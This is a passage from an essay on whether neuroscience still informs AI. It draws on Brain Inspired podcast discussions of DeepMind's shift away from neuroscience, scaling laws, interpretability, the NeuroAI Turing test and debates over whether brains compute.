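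This may turn out to be a good theory of neurons, but it wouldn't change where the transformer came from. Dzmitry Bahdanau introduced this kind of attention in a translation program in 2014. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2024, Bahdanau traced the idea to English lessons at school, where his eyes moved between a text and his translation of it. Introspection about translating is closer to psychology than to neuroscience. If the theory succeeds, it will be another case of AI helping neuroscience, one that neuroscientists have been slow to pursue. In *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously*, Neuroskeptic (2026) argued that transformers are the best available computational model of language and reasoning, but acknowledged that few neurobiologists use them as a template for the brain.

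### How DeepMind changed course

Pouget told the panel about talk in London that neuroscientists should no longer apply to DeepMind. The company mattered to his argument because it had once taken neuroscience more seriously than its rivals did. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience.

Stachenfeld, who worked there, confirmed that its neuroscience was "shrinking a lot", though it was "not entirely dead". Many of her colleagues had moved to machine learning, often to language models. Others were using methods from cognitive science to study language models. She and a few more were using AI to study brains, often with outside laboratories. She said this wasn't the original spirit of the team, which had set out to understand the brain in order to build AI.

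When Middlebrooks asked Stachenfeld in BI 193 whether DeepMind had failed, she said she didn't think so. The company had aimed to solve intelligence, with neuroscience as one route among several. The team had chosen questions that were open in both fields, such as how to keep learning without losing old skills and how to work out which earlier step led to a success. Matt Botvinick, the team's former head, called its members "bilingual". Some of their best work had little to do with brains. Stachenfeld, for example, used graph neural networks, which calculate how connected objects affect one another, to simulate physical systems.

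She attributed the change mainly to two papers on scaling. One showed that language models improve predictably as their size, training data and computing power increase. The other reported that some abilities appear quite suddenly as models grow. She called scale a "really reliable knob" for anyone who wants to turn money into better models.

DeepMind's change of course is good evidence for Pouget's view, since the company had the money to use neuroscience and employed people who knew both fields. But a company will usually choose an approach that is nearly certain to produce results over an uncertain one, even if the uncertain one would eventually have worked. Stachenfeld told the panel that she had no consistent view of whether neuroscience would matter to AI in the long run, and that neuroscientists don't need AI to justify their work.

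### Neuroscientists as investigators of AI

For years, people had hoped to carry particular mechanisms from brains to machines, such as the rules by which connections change. Dyer thought neuroscientists might now help more by investigating trained networks, because a transformer contains a great deal of information and nobody fully knows how it solves its tasks. Neuroscientists already know how to record from a complicated system and damage parts of it to see what stops working.

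There is at least one good example. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the visual cortex describes each scene with a few active neurons out of many. Their method represents a list of numbers a as a combination of patterns from a dictionary D, and penalises the use of many patterns at once. It chooses D and f to minimise

|a − D·f|² + λ|f|

Here f is the amount of each pattern present, and λ sets the penalty. When they applied the method to photographs, it produced patterns much like the edges that Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells respond to most. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a closely related method to separate the activity of a 512-unit layer in a small transformer into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Pouget could fairly call the underlying idea another old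 one, since it dated back 27 years, but it gave researchers a new way to look inside a language model.

Semafor's *Now hiring neuroscientists for AI* names this work, known as interpretability, and energy efficiency as the two areas where neuroscience overlaps most with what AI companies study. The Transmitter's *Trading places* is more cautious, arguing that machine-learning researchers who try to explain their networks run into the same trouble as neuroscientists, because these tools don't easily explain complex systems.

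In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and the University of Pennsylvania's Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of an old computer chip running Donkey Kong and two other games. When they removed transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. A careless researcher might have concluded that certain transistors were specific to Donkey Kong, although each one only performs some basic operation that the game happens to need. Jonas and Kording could observe every part of the chip at every moment, but the methods still did not reveal how it was organised. Full access to an artificial network therefore doesn't guarantee that researchers will understand it.

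### Whether neuroscience knows enough to guide anyone

Pitkow called learning "the biggest gaping hole in neuroscience". AI systems mostly learn by gradient descent, which uses backpropagation to reduce error in small steps. He said the brain doesn't do this, though it may approximate it, and that nobody knows how. Researchers can now record from about a million neurons at once in one animal, but they have no way to observe changes in its synapses, the connections between neurons, on anything like that scale.

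Working backwards from the neurons' activity is very hard, as Pitkow found when he tried it on a simple case. Suppose a neuron's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its two inputs always fire together with a strength of 1. An output of 1 could mean weights of 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.9 and 0.1. If the output later rises to 1.2, the neuron has learned something, but you can't tell from the recording which connection changed. In a brain, the same problem involves thousands of inputs to each neuron. Pitkow would like to measure the synapses directly during rapid learning, such as when a newly hatched bird fixes on its mother, and he thinks researchers are close to being able to do so.

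Neuroscientists' ignorance about learning limits what they can offer AI, but they can still contribute. For example, Fukushima borrowed the arrangement of cells in the visual cortex without knowing how the connections between them had formed.

Kording has published on both sides of the question. In 2016, he, Adam Marblestone and Greg Wayne proposed that brains, like deep networks, learn by optimizing objective functions, but that different brain areas use different ones at different ages. They hoped the comparison would help both fields. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Timothy Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out that a programmer can define a network that learns to recognize objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but that the trained network has millions of weights. They suspected that brains, too, would be easier to understand through their rules for learning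 and development than through what those rules produce. If so, those rules are the most useful part of the brain to understand, but Pitkow says nobody can yet measure them.

Pitkow recalled Kording saying in a recent conversation that "we don't understand anything" about the brain, though Pitkow thought that people understood some things.

More recently, Kording has argued for reading the brain's wiring directly, down to the molecular detail of each connection, and simulating the result, according to the notes for his interview on the Juan Benet Podcast. This would be a daunting task. A map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which a large consortium published in 2025, contains about 523 million synapses, and it is a snapshot that does not show how they change. Still, Kording (2026) wrote in *What I built, what shifted my priors, and why I'm optimistic* that the field was moving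 fast. The podcast notes also list his view that AI and people are intelligent along different dimensions. If he is right, AI could surpass people on many tasks without becoming much like them, and neuroscience would matter most to those who want AI to resemble people.

### The scaling bet at the end of 2026

Agüera y Arcas said in 2024 that he saw no obvious ceiling to scaling. None has appeared since.

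Pretraining is the stage at which a language model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. In the first of the papers that Stachenfeld had in mind, Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that loss L falls with computing power C roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.89. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 2.38. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.33 and the second by only 0.29, so progress should slow unless computing power grows ever faster.

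OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, records the pretraining loss of the company's base models on unseen samples of its own code. The evaluation group METR used those data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Broader tests also show no plateau. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, and in September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend.

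The stall Zador was waiting for has therefore not arrived. The faster fall in loss could come from more computing power, better methods or data, or a combination of these. Zador had conceded that engineers might find what is missing by themselves, and better methods would fit that possibility.

None of this shows whether brain research could have helped, because no otherwise identical company spent part of its budget on neuroscience and can be compared with OpenAI. The measurements also leave out how little language a child needs, the gap that Agüera y Arcas stressed, since a lower loss doesn't show whether a model needed less text to reach it. A child who hears 15,000 words a day has heard about 22 million by the age of four, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in April 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

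### What each field may still gain

Sussillo, whose pendulum Pouget rejected, has worked at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and holds an academic appointment at Stanford. In March 2026 he discussed why scaling transformers alone won't produce conscious AI, according to the description of Into the Impossible's *Meta NeuroScientist SHOCKED Me* (2026). Whether scaling will keep producing more capable AI is a separate question.

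On 27 October 2026, Emily Singer interviewed him about the two fields in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* According to the magazine's caption, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may still reveal something useful to AI in the long term. Sussillo's work on a Meta wristband is an example of the short-term gain. The wristband picks up the electrical activity of muscles, which neural networks can translate into computer commands. The caption puts no date on the long-term gain, so a few more years of AI progress without neuroscience would not refute the claim.

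## Middlebrooks's own doubts and hopes

Middlebrooks asks a lot of leading questions, and they don't always express his own opinion. In BI 198, he asked Zador whether deep learning might lead neuroscientists to mistake the map for the territory, and Zador called it a leading question. Later in that conversation, Middlebrooks asked whether DeepMind had "failed". He agreed at once when Zador said it hadn't, and admitted he had asked because it was "a hotter take". But on the COSYNE panel in 2024, he introduced several complaints with "I think" or "like I do", so it is fair to treat those as his own.

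### Whether neuroscientists need AI's approval

Early in Brain Inspired's recording of the panel, Middlebrooks said he thought neuroscientists "desperately want AI to be influenced by neuroscience". He asked Stachenfeld whether the field was a desperate attention seeker, and she said she might be one herself. She said she drew on neuroscience when she worked on AI methods, but called this a weak claim because everyone takes ideas from whatever they trained in.

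When he asked whether the relationship was healthy, she said that neuroscientists don't need AI to justify their work. She was thinking of people who say a problem is interesting because AI can't solve it yet. She would consider it unhealthy to do neuroscience mainly for validation from AI.

Middlebrooks's remark is about motives, so it can't show that any particular claim of influence is false, but it is a good reason to check such claims against what engineers say. Pillow did this on the panel when he cited LeCun's statements that Hubel and Wiesel's work had inspired him.

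Dyer, who started out in machine learning, said she was coming round to the idea that the brain could inspire AI. Middlebrooks told her, "I kind of think the opposite." He didn't explain, but he may have meant that he had grown more doubtful, or only that he had come from the other direction, from brains to AI.

### Whatever model is new

Middlebrooks also complained that neuroscientists take up each new AI model as a theory of the brain. Twenty years ago, he said, the brain was a Boltzmann machine (an early kind of neural network whose units switch on and off partly at random), ten years ago it was a convolutional network, and now it's a transformer. He compared this to looking for your keys under the lamp post because that's where the light is. Later he asked whether anyone else felt, as he did, that neuroscience was "paying way too much attention to AI".

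In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the neuroscientist Christof Koch said that people have always compared brains to the most advanced machinery. Pillow accepted this, mentioning the steam engine and the telegraph, but he thought neural networks were different because they can be used to make quantitative predictions about how neurons respond. With networks trained on vast amounts of data, researchers can work out what neurons in the higher visual areas and the language areas are doing.

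Stachenfeld expected that neuroscientists would look back and find they had often forced a poor fit. She still thought it was sensible to try a lot of things while the models were new.

An audience member who had helped teach a course at the University of Pennsylvania for eight years said that students used to ask how to build a feature of the brain into a neural network. Now they say that their network doesn't need the feature, and ask why the brain has it. Some of the teacher's colleagues were horrified by the change and others were delighted.

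Pillow's reply addresses the objection that these models are only metaphors, but several models can predict equally well. Aran Nayebi, who works on machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, told Middlebrooks in BI 209 (April 2025) that vision transformers match the visual cortex about as well as convolutional networks do. A good match therefore doesn't show which kind of network the brain resembles, and researchers also need to know how good a match to expect.

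### The NeuroAI Turing test

Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Nayebi also wants to compare what happens inside the machine and the brain. He calls this comparing "representations", meaning only the activity of a population of neurons or artificial units. Middlebrooks pointed out that philosophers mean much more by the word.

Suppose that researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and to a network. They record from one area of the monkey's brain and from part of the network, and choose a measure s of how well one set of activity matches the other. Neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so no model can predict them perfectly. Researchers often allow for this noise and treat everything that remains as the model's failure. Nayebi objects that two animals of the same species would differ even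 if their neurons were free of noise. He therefore treats a second animal as if it were another model, and the network passes if

s(network, animal) ≥ s(second animal, animal)

Nayebi gave an example from a widely used set of recordings, made while animals looked at pictures. When his group allowed only for noise, the models reached 50% or 60% of the possible score, and the researchers concluded that vision models needed major advances. When they used other animals as the standard, the figure was 90%. Both figures can be right, because a network that scores 0.60 when a second animal scores 0.67 has reached about 90% of the second animal's score. Most of the apparent gap was ordinary variation between animals. Nayebi concluded that researchers should collect harder data instead of spending heavily to improve their scores on this set.

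Middlebrooks objected that the researcher chooses the measure, so "it almost sounds like I can pass it if I want to". Nayebi conceded that someone could pick a trivial measure, but said scientists have to judge for themselves whether a question is worth asking. Middlebrooks then imagined a model that matched only a certain rhythm in brain activity, which some researchers regard as a by-product. Others could call matching it a worthless goal. Nayebi replied that scientists argue about such things all the time, and that a complete theory of the brain would have to pass on many measures.

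Middlebrooks also asked why a network's internal workings should matter if it does the same job in a different way. Nayebi granted that the argument was reasonable. But he said that when engineers built better vision systems for their own purposes, those systems also became better models of the visual cortex. He added that language models are the best predictors so far of activity in the brain's language areas. He thinks this happens because hard problems have few solutions. Middlebrooks called the result "astonishing".

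A pass would mean that the network is as good a stand-in for an animal as another animal is, for those pictures, that brain area and that measure. It wouldn't mean that the network and the animal work by the same mechanism, and Nayebi said even the 90% figure didn't mean anyone had solved object recognition. A pass also wouldn't help Zador's case much, because if engineers end up with brain-like networks while ignoring brains, they have less reason to study brains.

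### Copying an animal's goals

In BI 198, Middlebrooks questioned the use of animal goals because he doubted whether replicating people, with some 16 or 17 competing evolved goals, was the best use of AI. Zador replied that he wanted only the method of trading goals off. That leaves room for very different goals. Most people care a great deal about their own survival, for example, while an ant will readily die for its colony. A robot should avoid walking into a lava pit, but it need not value its existence as a person does.

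Zador and Middlebrooks had a similar disagreement about driving. Zador wanted self-driving cars to make the kinds of mistakes that people make, and Middlebrooks objected that people aren't great drivers. Zador answered that he didn't want cars to copy drunk or distracted drivers, and that people can mostly agree on which mistakes are reasonable. This reply is sensible, but it weakens his original demand, because a car can make mistakes that make sense to people without working like a person. Engineers might build such a car without neuroscience.

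The two men agreed that coordination is what makes the problem hard. Middlebrooks said that people who build cognitive architectures, programs that combine modules for different mental abilities, have found it harder to coordinate the modules than to get each one working. He repeated the point to Nayebi, who agreed but said that some individual modules are still hard to build, especially one that predicts how the world will change.

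So Zador has probably identified a real problem, but neuroscientists don't have a solution to give engineers. When Zador said he couldn't turn neuromodulation into a principle for machines, Middlebrooks made a similar point, replying that nobody knew the principles in animals either.

### A disputed word and what would count as success

Middlebrooks has only mild reservations about the word "NeuroAI". At a workshop on a boat in Norway in 2024, he asked about 30 participants whether they liked it. Some didn't, and a few defended it with a passion that surprised him. He told Zador that it was the least clumsy name available. He agrees, though, with the long-standing critics of the term "artificial intelligence". Zador hadn't liked "NeuroAI" at first either. He used phrases like "the intersection of neuroscience and AI" in proposals until a colleague, Cat Donaldson, told him they were clumsy,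 and he credits her with persuading him to settle on "NeuroAI".

A bigger problem is that people use the word "NeuroAI" for different things. Grace Hwang and Joe Monaco had organised a workshop on bringing NeuroAI into the BRAIN Initiative, a US government research programme. In Middlebrooks (2024), *Grace Hwang and Joe Monaco discuss the future of NeuroAI* (BI 200), Hwang said that some people mean using AI to help neuroscience and others mean using neuroscience to help AI. A project could therefore succeed completely in one sense without contributing anything in the other.

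The Norwegian workshop was titled "Validating models: How would success in NeuroAI look like?" Middlebrooks recorded two *Brain Inspired* episodes there with Gaute Einevoll, who hosts the podcast *Theoretical Neuroscience*. In *BI 195 Ken Harris and Andreas Tolias*, they asked the two neuroscientists how AI had affected their research and their ideas about minds. *BI 196 Cristina Savin and Tim Vogels* has more specific examples. Savin's lab uses recurrent networks to study learning, and Vogels uses AI tools to explore the vast range of possible rules for how synapses change.

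According to the notes for BI 196, these tools have changed how the speakers think about the brain "without fundamentally altering the structure of our questions", which is a useful but modest effect. Monaco hoped for more in BI 200, saying NeuroAI might "dislodge some of these stale debates" and lead to a new conception of what goes on in brains.

Daniel Levenstein of Yale set a more exact standard in Brain Inspired's *BI 245 Dan Levenstein* (2 September 2026). He wants to build networks that support memory and navigation the way the hippocampus and cortex do, with activity that looks like recordings from those areas. When he disturbs a network as an experimenter might disturb an animal's hippocampus, its activity and behaviour should also change predictably. This is stricter than only comparing recordings, because a model that matches a healthy brain may still respond differently when disturbed.

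### What he still hopes for

Middlebrooks still says in the description of his show that neuroscience and AI "work better together". He defended that idea in BI 245 after Levenstein joked that researchers can't agree on what NeuroAI means but all draw the same "stupid loop" from the brain to AI and back. Middlebrooks said, "we wouldn't be using it if we didn't really believe in the loop".

He is most enthusiastic about using AI to study brains. He told Nayebi that the early convolutional models of the visual system were part of what first interested him in the approach. But around the end of 2024, he told Andrea Hiott that he was "of two minds" about it. He was still advertising his course, *Neuro-AI: The Quest to Explain Intelligence*, at the end of the COSYNE recording, but by BI 245 he no longer mentioned it in his closing message.

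Middlebrooks thinks AI models fail to account for time. A recurrent network goes through the same sequence of states whether the run takes 12 seconds or 12 years, he told Levenstein, but an animal that reacts too slowly to a lion dies. He assumed this difference mattered for understanding cognition, but he wasn't sure. Levenstein thought researchers could build time into their models by running a network continuously in a simulated world instead of in separate trials. His lab already studies an AI agent in a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, where it has to eat, drink and avoid zombies.

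Levenstein defends neural networks as a "model organism", like a mouse with a version of Alzheimer's disease. Understanding memory loss in the mouse doesn't mean scientists understand it in patients yet, but they can examine the mouse more closely. He admits that an artificial neuron is a cartoon of a real one and a layer a cartoon of a brain region. He values networks because no other kind of model connects quantitatively with every level, from cells to behaviour.

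One of his projects also shows how a biological idea can help an artificial network. His lab trained networks whose units communicate in spikes, as neurons do, to search a grid for rewards. The researchers also trained each network to keep its firing rate r near a target r₀, for instance by adding a penalty such as

(r − r₀)²

Each unit becomes more active when it fires too little and less active when it fires too much. Levenstein said that these networks learned faster and were less likely to fail suddenly during training, and that the intervals between their spikes looked much like those in brains. The tasks are far simpler than the ones AI companies work on, but this is the kind of help Zador hopes neuroscience can give.

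### Whether brains compute

Later in BI 245, Middlebrooks said he was surprising himself by beginning to question whether everything in the brain is computation. He had learned to think that way, and it was why neural networks had seemed so exciting. His doubts were partly a reaction to people who worry that AI might become conscious. He felt strongly that no AI had a mind to worry about, but he admitted that it was "terrible as a scientist" to rely on intuition, and said he needed to prove the claim to himself. He was now looking into how living things organise themselves, and why metabolism and time might matter. He wasn't sure whether he had gone "too far out at sea".

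Levenstein saw no reason why researchers couldn't build such organisation into a neural network. "No, it can't though," Middlebrooks replied, because an organism has to build itself. Its parts create the conditions that keep it going, and those conditions maintain the parts. In Levenstein's model, a programmer had chosen the target firing rate from outside. Levenstein agreed that the real question was how such targets could emerge on their own, and said he didn't know.

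Middlebrooks's objection works against a fixed target but is less convincing against all possible networks. A designer could supply only some starting rules, much as a genome does, and Zador's group is already trying to grow networks that way. But those networks still grow towards a task that somebody chose, and they don't have to keep themselves alive. Middlebrooks also said he didn't want an artificial network to be alive or have its own goals, though that is the part of biology that now interests him most.

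In 2026 he invited many guests who doubt that computation explains the mind, or want to say more exactly what it is:

- Romain Brette, who works on theories of the brain in Paris, appeared in Brain Inspired's *BI 235 Romain Brette*.
- Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* is about the view that living things must continually regenerate themselves and judge what matters, and that AI "does not and cannot".
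- Middlebrooks (2026), *Marco Facchin explores the ever-shifting landscape of neuroscience theory and philosophy*, from August, features a philosopher who had run a workshop called Beyond Neuro-computationalism.
- In November, Nima Dehghani explained how computation can arise in physical systems, in The Transmitter's *What makes computation possible in brains?* (2026).
- On 2 December, in BI 251, Luiz Pessoa, Xaq Pitkow and Luis Favela debated whether scientists should use the word "computation" for brain activity at all.

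These are the guests' subjects and opinions, and they don't show that Middlebrooks has made up his mind. The title of BI 251 says that brains "aren't computational machines", but The Transmitter describes the episode as a debate. In 2026 he also hosted Tom Griffiths, who uses neural networks, logic and probability to explain thought. The show had already addressed the question in 2021, when the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta discussed computation and the mind in BI 114. She returned to the subject on another podcast, in *Why the brain is not a computer* (Cooperrider, 2026).

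People who say that the brain computes usually mean that its thinking consists of steps that other hardware could also carry out. Brette rejects this, as Wang (2026) explains in *大脑是不是一台计算机？* ("Is the brain a computer?"). An engineer can set the weights of an artificial network to any values, but nobody sets the strengths of a brain's synapses, which change by themselves, like the temperature of a light bulb. Brette adds that evolution can't be the brain's programmer because it has no goals. But his contrast between weights and synapses is less sharp than it looks, because an artificial network's weights also change by a rule during training, although an engineer still chooses the rule and the objective.

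Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith give a different argument that brains are not computers. They say people cope with some systems that are too complex for any computer to model well enough. If brains were computers, they argue, people could cope only by modelling these systems. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) sets out this argument and defends the opposing view. The weak point seems to be the claim that a computer could cope only by modelling. A simple program can keep a boat on course by repeatedly correcting its heading, without predicting the waves.

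The answer affects how much neuroscience could ever contribute to AI. Nayebi is looking for algorithms that run in brains and could also run on a machine. If brains compute, neuroscientists may find such algorithms and pass them on to engineers. If thinking depends on having a living body that maintains itself, neuroscientists could understand thinking very well and still have little that an engineer could use. Zador's hope of finding nature's solution to AI's next problem would then be much weaker.

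But engineers don't have to wait for the answer. When Brette questioned in 2019 whether "coding" was a good metaphor for what neurons do, a group of DeepMind researchers replied that AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program, had succeeded without any ideas about neural coding.
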